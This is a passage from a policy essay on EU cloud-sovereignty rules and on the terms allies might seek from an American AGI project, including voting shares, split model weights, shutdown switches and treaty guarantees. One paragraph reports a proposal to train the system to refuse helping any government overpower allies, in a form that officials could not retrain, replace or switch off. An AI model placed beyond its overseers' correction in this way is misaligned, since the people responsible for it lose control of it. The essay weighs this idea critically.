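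The German government would therefore have to decide which level applies to the economics ministry's file on the machine-tool maker. It might put the company's letters at Level 2 and the officials' notes on American pressure at Level 3. If the ministry's current provider did not qualify, the ministry would have at most 12 months to move to one that did.

The Act's exemptions would let a public body buy an unrecognised service if no recognised one met its needs, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. The first exemption could become important for AI. A ministry that needed one of the strongest models might find that only American companies offered it, and could then ask to use an American service that failed the sovereignty test.

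None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council of member states' governments must both approve the Act, and Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026) notes that they may change it first. The Parliament's research service still classed it as legislation in progress on 18 November 2026. A week earlier, Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported support in the Parliament for the Act's general aim.

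### Can American providers qualify?

The hyperscalers' European data centres could probably meet Level 1 of the four tiers with few changes. An American-owned provider cannot reach Level 3 unless the United States changes its laws, and it cannot reach Level 4 even then. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) claims that the tiers set "standards no US provider can legally meet", which is roughly right for Levels 3 and 4 but wrong for Level 1. Tech Times blames the CLOUD Act, but repealing that law would not be enough, because sanctions and export controls would remain obstacles.

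Level 2 is harder to judge. It allows American ownership, but the provider must show that foreign access and disruption are "prevented". Amazon's separate German cloud has the strongest case, since American engineers cannot log in to it. But Amazon's contract lets it move a customer's content out of the EU to comply with a binding government order. An auditor who took "prevented" literally would have to fail the service, though a more lenient one might accept strong technical obstacles, such as encryption keys that only the customer holds.

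The national authority in the provider's home country would then decide whether to recognise the service. Other member states would have 60 days to object, and the Commission could settle a dispute. Two governments could easily read "prevented" differently, especially if one already relied on the provider.

American software can climb higher than American owners can. S3NS, Bleu and Delos have European owners, so they could aim for Level 3, but two conditions might cause trouble:

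- **Support:** At Level 3, technical help must come from EU residents and from companies free of foreign control. S3NS could not ask Google's engineers to help fix a fault.
- **Influence:** Auditors should check whether a foreign company influences the provider's strategy through commercial links. An operator that gets nearly all its software from one American supplier might fail this check.

None of the three could reach Level 4 with its present software, because Google and Microsoft control how that software develops.

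The same logic would apply to AI models. A Level 3 cloud could probably run a downloaded American model such as Gemma 4 on its own machines, but it could not send a ministry's questions to Anthropic's or OpenAI's computers, because a company under American control would then be processing the data.

### The earlier fight over certification

The EU has tried to agree on terms like these before. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, has spent years drafting a security certificate for cloud services. *EUCS* (2023), a draft of the certificate, reserved the top level for providers with European headquarters and no foreign control. France supported this, but the Netherlands and several other countries feared losing access to American services. A 2024 draft dropped the requirement, and the EU has still not adopted the certificate.

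The Commission now argues that a certificate can test technical security but is unsuited to judging foreign control. It has moved questions of control to the Act, which Hogan Lovells' *The EU's Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* describes as an attempt to extend ideas from France's SecNumCloud to the whole EU. Hogan Lovells calls the four tiers the most contested part of the proposal. The governments that resisted French terms in the certificate will also vote on the Act, though the order against Anthropic has given them a reason to reconsider.

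### American objections and European replies

Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Heiber (2026) argues in *Sovereignty Shouldn't Mean Exclusion* that Europe should trust American companies because the United States trusts European ones with some of its most sensitive defence work. Leonardo DRS, an Italian-owned company, is the only supplier of key components for the US Navy's ballistic missile submarines. Airbus is helping to build 42 satellites for the Pentagon's communications network, and Thales supplies parts of American passports. Heiber argues that shutting American companies out of comparable work in Europe would weaken the alliance's security.

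The examples are good evidence that allies can share sensitive work, but they also support some of the EU's demands. American rules require a foreign-owned company to limit its parent's influence before it can do classified work for the Pentagon, for instance by putting US citizens on its board. The Act requires something similar at Level 2. The American practice is therefore a fair argument against barring all foreign-owned providers at Level 4, but not against making them prove their independence.

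A component supplier also has less power over its customer than a cloud provider does. Italy could hold up future deliveries if it fell out with Washington, but the submarines already at sea would keep working. A cloud provider can stop a service the same day. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen said the aim in critical fields was that "we are always able to control the services and control the data in Europe", as quoted by Tech Times.

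The US government had objected to European digital rules before the Commission proposed the Act. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative called several of them discriminatory and threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. Its list of possible targets included SAP, which owns Delos, and Capgemini, which co-owns Bleu. None of the Act's four tiers would protect a local operator from pressure on its parent company.

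The Commission's legal answer is that international procurement rules allow exceptions to protect public order, so the higher tiers apply only to work that meets the "public order" test. But that test limits how much the Act would change. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to build up European alternatives. Their conclusion is plausible, since most public bodies could keep buying from the hyperscalers at Level 1.

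Some European companies want stricter terms. Eurosmart, which represents the digital security industry, calls for closing Level 3 to all foreign-controlled providers in its *Position Paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act CADA* (2026). It also wants to remove the exceptions that let customers' data leave the EU at Levels 2 and 3. EuroStack Industry Initiative's *A Proposed Framework for a "Buy European" Regulation of Strategic Digital Procurement* (2025), published before the Act appeared, went further by proposing a legal definition of a "sovereign European provider" for public buyers. These groups' members would gain business from such rules, while the US Chamber's members would lose it.

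The strongest objection is the burden on users. Customers of S3NS and of Amazon's separate European cloud already get fewer services and wait longer for good AI models. Moving also takes money and staff. The Commission expects cheaper IT systems and faster procurement to make up for these drawbacks, but that depends on European providers becoming much more competitive than they appear to be now, with a 15% market share.

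Supporters reply that the market share will not grow unless large customers move first, and that the tiers limit the cost to work that justifies it. This argument is convincing for email, databases and file storage, where European services are good enough for many offices, but less so for frontier AI. A government that insisted on a European model for its defence planning could get a much weaker one than its rivals have, and buying more European cloud services would not close that gap quickly.

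### Britain's looser terms

Britain has let American companies do some of its most sensitive computing without requiring local ownership. The Financial Times reported in 2021 that British intelligence agencies had chosen AWS to host secret material. In September 2025 the Ministry of Defence signed a £400 million contract for Google's air-gapped cloud. In both cases, Britain relied on keeping the data in the country and preventing the supplier from accessing it.

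Under the EU's proposal, an American company could not provide a Level 3 or Level 4 service this way, even if its engineers never saw the data. Britain has reasons to be more relaxed. Its intelligence services already share a great deal with their American counterparts, so a disclosure order would reveal less that Washington didn't already know. Britain's CLOUD Act agreement also lets providers contest some warrants. Japan has taken a similar approach for ordinary government systems, which run on Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the Japanese provider Sakura Internet.

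The difference between Britain and the EU may be narrowing. Adshead (2026) reported in *Data dive* in July that both were introducing measures to support their own technology after the United States showed it could use an AI "kill switch". In *Sovereignty Gets a Score*, written for the Canadian software company BlackBerry, Goodman (2026) expects governments elsewhere to copy the structure of the SEAL levels.

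Britain's terms do more to prevent disclosure than to guarantee access to new technology. Its air-gapped cloud could have kept running through an order like the one in June 2026, but only with the AI models already installed on it. The EU's condition that a country must not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology comes closer to the guarantee Britain lacked that month, but the EU cannot make Washington accept it.

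## What allies would ask of an American AGI project

Allied governments have so far asked Washington for access to American AI models and for the chance to test them before release. Researchers have proposed much more, including votes in a joint project, a share of its profits and switches that could shut it down. No allied government appears to have published terms for joining an AGI project, so the detailed proposals come from essays and papers, some of them presented as rough first attempts.

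### What governments have asked for

Most requests concern models that already exist, as did the G7 talks on "trusted partners" in June 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that the EU wanted access to Mythos to study the model's implications. Before the June order, Anthropic had let selected organisations in more than 15 countries, including power and water companies, use Mythos to scan their systems. European governments were still pressing for access before July's NATO summit in Ankara. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations.

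Britain has come closest to having a say in safety, because its AI Security Institute tests American models before their release. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the institute until American officials had reviewed them, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. The administration dropped the request about two weeks later, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The episode showed that Britain's early access depends on American permission.

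The main agreement on offer is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. Seven countries signed its declaration at the launch in December 2025, and 25 had signed by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank. The *Pax Silica* entry on Kris Yotam's wiki describes the declaration as non-binding. Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel all signed at the launch and lost access to Fable 5 six months later.

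Later texts under the initiative mostly record what the allies will do. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries committed to "pro-growth" policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In November ten governments signed a San Francisco Declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. None of the signatories listed in Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) is in the EU. The ten governments agreed to treat protecting supply chains as a shared endeavour, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

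Membership in Pax Silica may help an ally persuade Washington that it can keep technology safe. But membership also makes it more awkward for Japan or South Korea to threaten to withhold chip supplies, which are among their best bargaining tools. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that some observers see Pax Silica as a club whose members could enforce such chokepoints against outsiders. Membership gives them no comparable leverage over the United States.

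### Buying access

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks most allies should import frontier AI instead of building it. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, separates three risks for the importer:

- **Overcharging:** The supplier raises prices or keeps the full-strength model for customers who pay more. An ally can protect itself by making sure its data centres and software work with several suppliers' models.
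- **Throttled supply:** The supplier has too few chips for everyone and gives priority to American customers or to training its next model. Buying from data centres in several countries helps, as does building more at home.
- **Cut-off:** The supplier stops the service altogether. Leicht thinks no ally can remove this risk entirely, but suggests secure local data centres for defence work and a second-rank developer, such as France's Mistral, as a shared fallback.

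The cloud guarantees deal mainly with service being cut off. Suppose the German economics ministry has a contract that requires its AI service to keep running. The supplier might be able to slow that service severely to free chips for American customers without breaking the contract. An ally would therefore need a guaranteed amount of computing power as well as a guarantee of service.

Leicht prefers a "compute for access" bargain, in which an ally helps an American developer build a large data centre on the ally's territory. In return, the developer promises to sell the same models in the ally's market as in the US, at the same time. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Leicht estimated that a big data centre normally takes 18 to 24 months to build. A country that could offer a gigawatt of capacity within one to two years would have something worth trading.

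Leicht would rather have allies sign with developers than with the US government, which can reopen a deal over an unrelated dispute. The technology agreement between Britain and the United States stalled after American negotiators brought food standards into the talks in December 2025. Developers are not fully reliable either. OpenAI backed away from its part of the British plan, citing copyright rules and energy prices. But a developer with billions of dollars invested in Britain would have a strong reason to lobby Washington to exempt Britain from any restrictions.

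The June order was aimed only at foreigners, and Americans lost Fable 5 as a side effect. That makes the order a harder test of this idea than Leicht allows. He argues that it did not break the principle of equal access, because Americans lost the model too. A contract for equal access would have given Anthropic a reason to object, but not the legal right to keep providing the model.

Leicht accepts that restricted models such as Mythos need a different bargain. Foreign companies and agencies would have to meet security standards, probably written by the US government, covering their computer systems and their ties to China. Equal access for governments would be even harder to negotiate because it involves national security.

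In May 2026 Forethought, a British research organisation, published a plan for middle powers that sets a higher target. Under the plan, allies would insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. The plan suggests building data centres, buying shares in AI companies, using AI so widely that a cut-off would hurt those companies' revenue, and supporting American foreign policy. It also recommends a relationship with China close enough that the ally could credibly turn to Chinese models and sell its chip equipment to China.

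The China option could easily backfire. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht, cited a Wired report that Anthropic had helped provoke the June order by giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that the administration accused of having Chinese ties. If that is right, an ally that courted China to protect its access might lose it sooner.

### Joining as a member

An ally could also help pay for the project and share in running it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a public-private partnership in which the United States, its allies and the AI companies train frontier models together. Allies would contribute money, researchers, energy and their parts of the chip supply chain. The largest data centres would be in the United States, and American security agencies would guard them.

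Belfield doubts that Washington would give the allies votes, and thinks American officials would more likely inform and consult them and then decide. Belfield compares this with the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which the United States gets first use of the aircraft and the greatest military benefit. The allies' main protection would be their freedom to leave and take their contributions with them. Their threat to leave is strongest while the project still needs money and chips, and much weaker once it has built AGI.

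William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, wants the allies to have binding votes. Forethought published his proposal, "Intelsat for AGI", in January 2026 as work in progress. It is named after the international organisation that built the first worldwide satellite communications system. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to train them.

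Votes would be allocated by ownership. The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy 23%, and the last 10% would go to all countries that followed the project's rules. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone.

Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, or 66.7%, which leaves the United States 14.7 percentage points short. They would also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. If the eight allies split their 15% equally, each would have just under 1.9%. The results below assume that every share carries a vote:

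| In favour | Share of votes | Founders | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 52% | 1 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and five allied founders | 61.4% | 6 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
| United States and all eight allied founders | 67% | 9 of 9 | Passes | Passes |
| United States, four allied founders and all other shareholders | 92.5% | 5 of 9 | Passes | Fails |
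| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 of 9 | Fails | Fails |

Any four allied founders could therefore block a major decision, such as releasing a model's weights or changing the principles that govern its behaviour. But the allies could never pass one over American objections, so their votes would do little to restore access they had lost.

The rule has two weaknesses that an allied negotiator would want to fix. First, companies could buy only non-voting shares. If they bought the whole 23% and the project counted only voting shares, the American share would rise to 52 out of 77, or 67.5%, and the United States would pass the two-thirds test by itself. Second, the founders' test would then be the allies' only protection, but MacAskill's draft treaty leaves it out, although his summary of the plan includes it.

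The draft treaty's list of major decisions also omits cutting off an existing member, though it includes choosing the company, deploying a model and excluding a would-be member. The United States could therefore argue that suspending Germany's access was an ordinary decision and carry it with 52% of the vote.

The original Intelsat is some evidence that the United States can accept limits like these. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, but needed another 12.5% from other members for fourteen kinds of important decision. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40%.

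MacAskill's draft copies this sequence and promises a permanent agreement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. That delay is dangerous for allies because, although the United States still wanted other countries to join the satellite system in 1973, it might need very little from them five years after building AGI. Allies would do better to settle the permanent terms before the project begins.

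### Dividing control of the system

Votes don't protect members if one government can seize the machines, so MacAskill adds three technical safeguards. He would split the model weights among the founders, place half the computing power outside the United States, and give the leaders of every founding member access to switches that shut down the data centres.

The project would encrypt the weights and give each of the nine founders one part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six founders agreed. If American officials took the stored copy, or a spy broke into a single government's vault, they would have only one of the nine parts and could not read the weights.

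A running model is less secure because the data centre has to decrypt the weights to answer questions. The encryption keys that Microsoft's customers can hold have the same weakness. If the United States took over a working data centre on its soil, it might be able to copy the weights from the machines' memory, so the allies would have to use their shutdown switches first. Confidential computing would make copying harder but would not rule it out.

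Compared with the promises of the sovereign clouds, these measures would give allies much more:

- **Data residency:** A data centre in Germany could process the economics ministry's questions there, as a European cloud region can. It would also hold machines that the project needs. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that host governments could seize such assets as a last resort if Washington broke its word.
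- **Local control:** The advisory board of Amazon's European cloud can only give opinions, whereas the founders' votes on major decisions would be binding.
- **Continuity of service:** If any six parts were enough to unlock the weights, six of the eight allies could do so without the United States and run the model on the half of the machines outside it. The closest equivalent in cloud computing is a local operator that already has the software.

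This last possibility is the most valuable to allies and the hardest for Washington to accept. An arrangement that lets six allies keep the system running without the United States also lets them take it over against American wishes. Washington could insist that its own part always be required, but that would give it the veto over continued service that the allies were trying to avoid.

The shutdown switches, by contrast, are meant to deter the United States from withdrawing access. The May 2026 plan suggests that allies could respond to a withdrawal by destroying American data centres, so that Washington would lose by breaking the agreement. Using a switch would not restore the ministry's access, and it could take the service away from other allies as well. If nine governments had such switches, any of them could trip one by mistake or use it for blackmail. Bostrom mentions a safer version,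 in which a set number of parties have to agree before the hardware shuts down.

### Terms that cloud contracts leave out

An ally of an AGI project would have reason to ask questions that a tax office does not ask when it buys cloud storage: who else gets a better version of the product, how the provider designs it and what the provider does with its profits.

Allies would want equal access because a service can run perfectly and still be inferior to the one American users have. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If American banks get a model six months before German banks do, they can find weaknesses in their own systems and develop products while their rivals wait. Leicht thinks such a lead could compound, because each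 improvement helps produce the next. An ally would want the same models on the same day, with the same capacity and safeguards. It could probably get this for commercial models, but it is unlikely to get the versions that American intelligence agencies use.

Allies would find it harder to obtain a say in development and safety. Even if Germany never used the project's system, it would share the danger if nobody could control it. Cloud customers can at most inspect code and approve updates. Under MacAskill's proposal, the project's founding members would vote on which company builds the system, when to deploy it and what principles it follows, including a ban on loyalty to any one country. A more modest demand would be a permanent right for allied institutes to test each model before release. Washington could not suspend this right, as it briefly did with Britain's.

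Allies would also want a share of the gains if AGI moved a large part of the world's income to the United States. MacAskill would pay members in proportion to what they invest. If the founders split their 15% equally, Germany would get about 1.9% of the profits. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if trends continue, and Germany's share would be about $19 billion. Bostrom would rather let foreign governments and citizens buy shares in a private AGI company, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. That would be quicker to arrange, but most shares would go to people and countries that are already rich.

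The May 2026 plan gives a reason why allies might prosper without owning any of the project. AI needs factories, skilled workers and customers before it produces much of value, and most of these are outside the United States. If AI companies compete on price, much of the gain could go to the people who use AI. But this requires several suppliers, so it is much less reassuring if a single state-run project replaces them.

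The most important term missing from cloud contracts is an assurance that the United States will not use the system against the ally. No cloud contract bars Microsoft from helping the US government prepare for trade talks with Germany, because cloud storage would not give the government much of an advantage, whereas AGI might. MacAskill's draft treaty would commit the project not to use AI to violate any country's sovereignty.

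The May 2026 plan would build this promise into the system itself by training it to refuse to help any government overpower the allies. Such a refusal would bind the United States only if American officials could not retrain, replace or switch off the system. They would in effect have permanently handed military power to a machine, which the plan acknowledges might seem insane to them. The allies would also need to verify that no combination of people and other AI systems could defeat it. As a more practical first step, which the plan also recommends, the allies could demand to see the rules that govern AI systems in the US government and press for military AI that obeys international law.

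### Why a frozen copy is weak insurance

An ally that could get none of these terms might settle for a copy of the weights on its own machines. The copy could keep running after a cut-off, but it would quickly fall behind.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model can complete half the time. It reported in November 2026 that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months. A year contains 3.3 such periods, and doubling 3.3 times multiplies the length by about ten. If the pace holds, a copy would compare with the newest models as follows:

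| Time since the cut-off | Length of task the copy can handle, compared with the newest model |
|---|---|
| 18 days | 89% |
| 3.6 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 31% |
| 1 year | 10% |
| 2 years | 1% |

A copy would therefore have been excellent protection against the 18-day order of June 2026, but it would be poor protection against a year-long dispute. A model that could do 27 hours of skilled work when the cut-off began could still do only 27 hours a year later, while the newest American models could do about 270, or nearly seven working weeks.

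METR's tasks are mostly in software, and the pace could slow. The copy would also still do its existing work as well as before, so a pensions agency that used it to answer letters might hardly notice. The loss would be serious where the ally faces an opponent with newer AI, as in cyber defence or trade negotiations.

An ally would also need enough machines to run the model. Leicht argues that an importer can't stockpile AI capability, because every answer uses computing power at the moment someone asks for it. An ally with the weights and a small data centre could keep a few ministries supplied, but not a whole economy. The weights are best seen as a backup that gives the ally time to settle the dispute or find another supplier.

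### Promises made by the US government

The US government can promise not to issue a cut-off order, whereas Microsoft can only promise to contest one. It is unclear how firmly the government can bind itself to that promise.

A presidential statement or a non-binding declaration is the weakest form of guarantee, since the president or a successor can change course. Congress could offer a stronger one by passing a law that exempted named allies from export controls on the project's models. The Commerce Department could not override such a law with a letter unless the law gave it an emergency exception, but a later Congress could repeal the law.

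A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which makes it harder to obtain and more embarrassing to break, but its force inside the United States is limited. American courts give treaties and federal statutes equal rank, and the Supreme Court held in 1888 that the later one prevails. If Congress later passed a law cutting off foreigners, American companies and courts would have to follow it even if it violated a treaty with Germany. Germany could complain that the United States had broken international law, but its ministry would still be without the service. The Supreme Court also held in 2008 that American courts cannot enforce every treaty directly, so allies would need clear wording or a separate law to make theirs enforceable.

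The president may also be able to leave a treaty without asking Congress. Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan that way, and the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge by members of Congress in 1979. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. An AGI treaty could come with similar protection, but nobody has yet tested whether the NATO restriction is constitutional. A long notice period would help less than usual if models improve tenfold in a year.

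Allies have a specific historical reason for caution. Belfield notes that Britain and Canada contributed research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, but the United States excluded them from decisions and denied them the bomb after the war. Franklin Roosevelt had secretly agreed with Winston Churchill in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat. Congress, most of whose members did not know of the agreement, ended the collaboration by law in 1946. The United States resumed close nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1958, after Britain had tested its own hydrogen bomb.

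Bostrom would rely less on new treaties and more on property rights, which American courts have long protected. His model would combine widespread foreign shareholding with repeated public pledges, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company or force foreigners to sell. American investors would have a reason to resist if the government broke these pledges, because they would lose money too. But this model protects foreigners' ownership better than their access to the company's services. For example, the US government could let German shareholders keep their dividends but forbid the company to serve the German army.

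### Leverage on both sides

No American court can guarantee the promise, so allies would want the United States to lose something by breaking it. Their best leverage is the chip supply chain, especially the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips.

This leverage takes effect slowly. If the Netherlands stopped exporting machines tomorrow, chip factories would keep using the ones they have, and American data centres would keep their existing chips. The shortage would take months or years to become serious, whereas the German ministry would lose its service the same day Washington cut it off. Withholding spare parts and maintenance would have an effect sooner. The threat could therefore deter a long cut-off much better than a sudden one that Washington expected to be brief.

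The United States can also retaliate. ASML makes parts of its light sources in California, so American export controls could disrupt its production. Japan and South Korea depend on American forces for their defence, so it is doubtful that they would risk an open confrontation over AI. Washington could also offer one ally an exemption to break up a common front. Leicht thinks Britain would be an obvious target for such an offer.

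Allies would be in a stronger position if they agreed on joint terms before negotiating, as MacAskill recommends. He also thinks their threats need not be very credible, because the United States would give up little under his proposal and keep control of most decisions. That seems too optimistic, since letting six allies unlock the weights would be a major concession. With their leverage over the chip supply chain, allies are more likely to win equal commercial access and a guaranteed supply of chips than shared control of the weights.

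### The security case against spreading the weights

American officials would have a serious objection to placing model weights abroad, because every additional site gives thieves another building to break into and more employees to bribe or blackmail. Thieves could use a stolen copy to attack computer systems or design weapons, and no one could recall it.

Belfield reports that in 2024 no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level is needed to stop criminal gangs or disloyal staff, and the fourth or fifth to stop a determined foreign state. The top two levels involve intrusive background checks, windowless offices and bans on personal devices. Every country that held a copy of the model would need to maintain that level of security.

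Excluding allies from the Manhattan Project would not have stopped Soviet spying on it. Klaus Fuchs, the spy whom advocates of a purely American project often cite, was a British citizen, but several of the other atomic spies were Americans. The United States also shares some of its most sensitive intelligence with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which suggests that a few allies could meet its standards. Extending the same trust to all 27 EU members would be harder.

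The objection is strongest against complete copies that run in many countries and weaker against MacAskill's split weights, since a thief would have to steal from six governments to obtain the stored model. As a compromise, Belfield proposes that the project send weights to licensed organisations in each member country. Inspectors would watch for copying and dangerous modifications, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors uranium fuel. The German ministry could then use a model that ran in Germany under German operators. But if the inspectors could disable the model remotely, Washington might order them to do so in a crisis.

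### Building a model without the United States

Some researchers conclude that no American promise will be good enough. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, argue that countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese systems, whose suppliers can restrict access or copy their data, or go without and fall behind. They propose that middle powers pool their computing power, data and researchers. Of the 100 most cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

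They believe such a partnership could reach the frontier without matching American spending, by concentrating on promising methods and on reliability. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June order, Leicht (2026) estimates a far higher cost, about $500 billion over four years. More than half would go on some three million advanced Nvidia chips and the data centres to house them. The five large AI centres the EU plans to have by 2027 would together hold at least 500,000 chips, about a sixth as many.

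Leicht's estimate is rough but probably closer to the truth than the lower figures, which come largely from the cost of training a single model. A leading developer also needs computing power for thousands of experiments and for the AI agents that do much of its research. Leicht said in the interview that waiting six months would add at least $100 billion, which would put the price at about $600 billion by the end of 2026.

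Securing American chips and, at first, American coding agents might be harder for the allies' own project than finding the money, because Washington could withhold both. Leicht suggests that the allies threaten in return to restrict lithography machines and other supplies, partly so that Nvidia would lobby on their behalf. But they would then be using their best leverage to protect their own project, and would have little left to secure access to American models in the meantime.

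A cheaper project that stayed a few months behind would be useful for confidential work and put some pressure on American prices. Leicht considers it poor insurance against a cut-off, because followers learn partly by studying and copying the leading models, and they could not do this if Washington blocked access to them. At the pace of progress METR has measured, models four months behind could handle tasks less than half as long as those the leading models can handle.

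Leicht still prefers to bargain for access and doubts that governments will ever pay for the alternative. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) argue that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. That is sensible advice as long as they keep getting the models, but following it also means that losing access would do them more harm. Belfield thinks a rival project is useful even if it remains a second choice, because a credible plan to build one could persuade Washington to offer the allies better terms in the American project.
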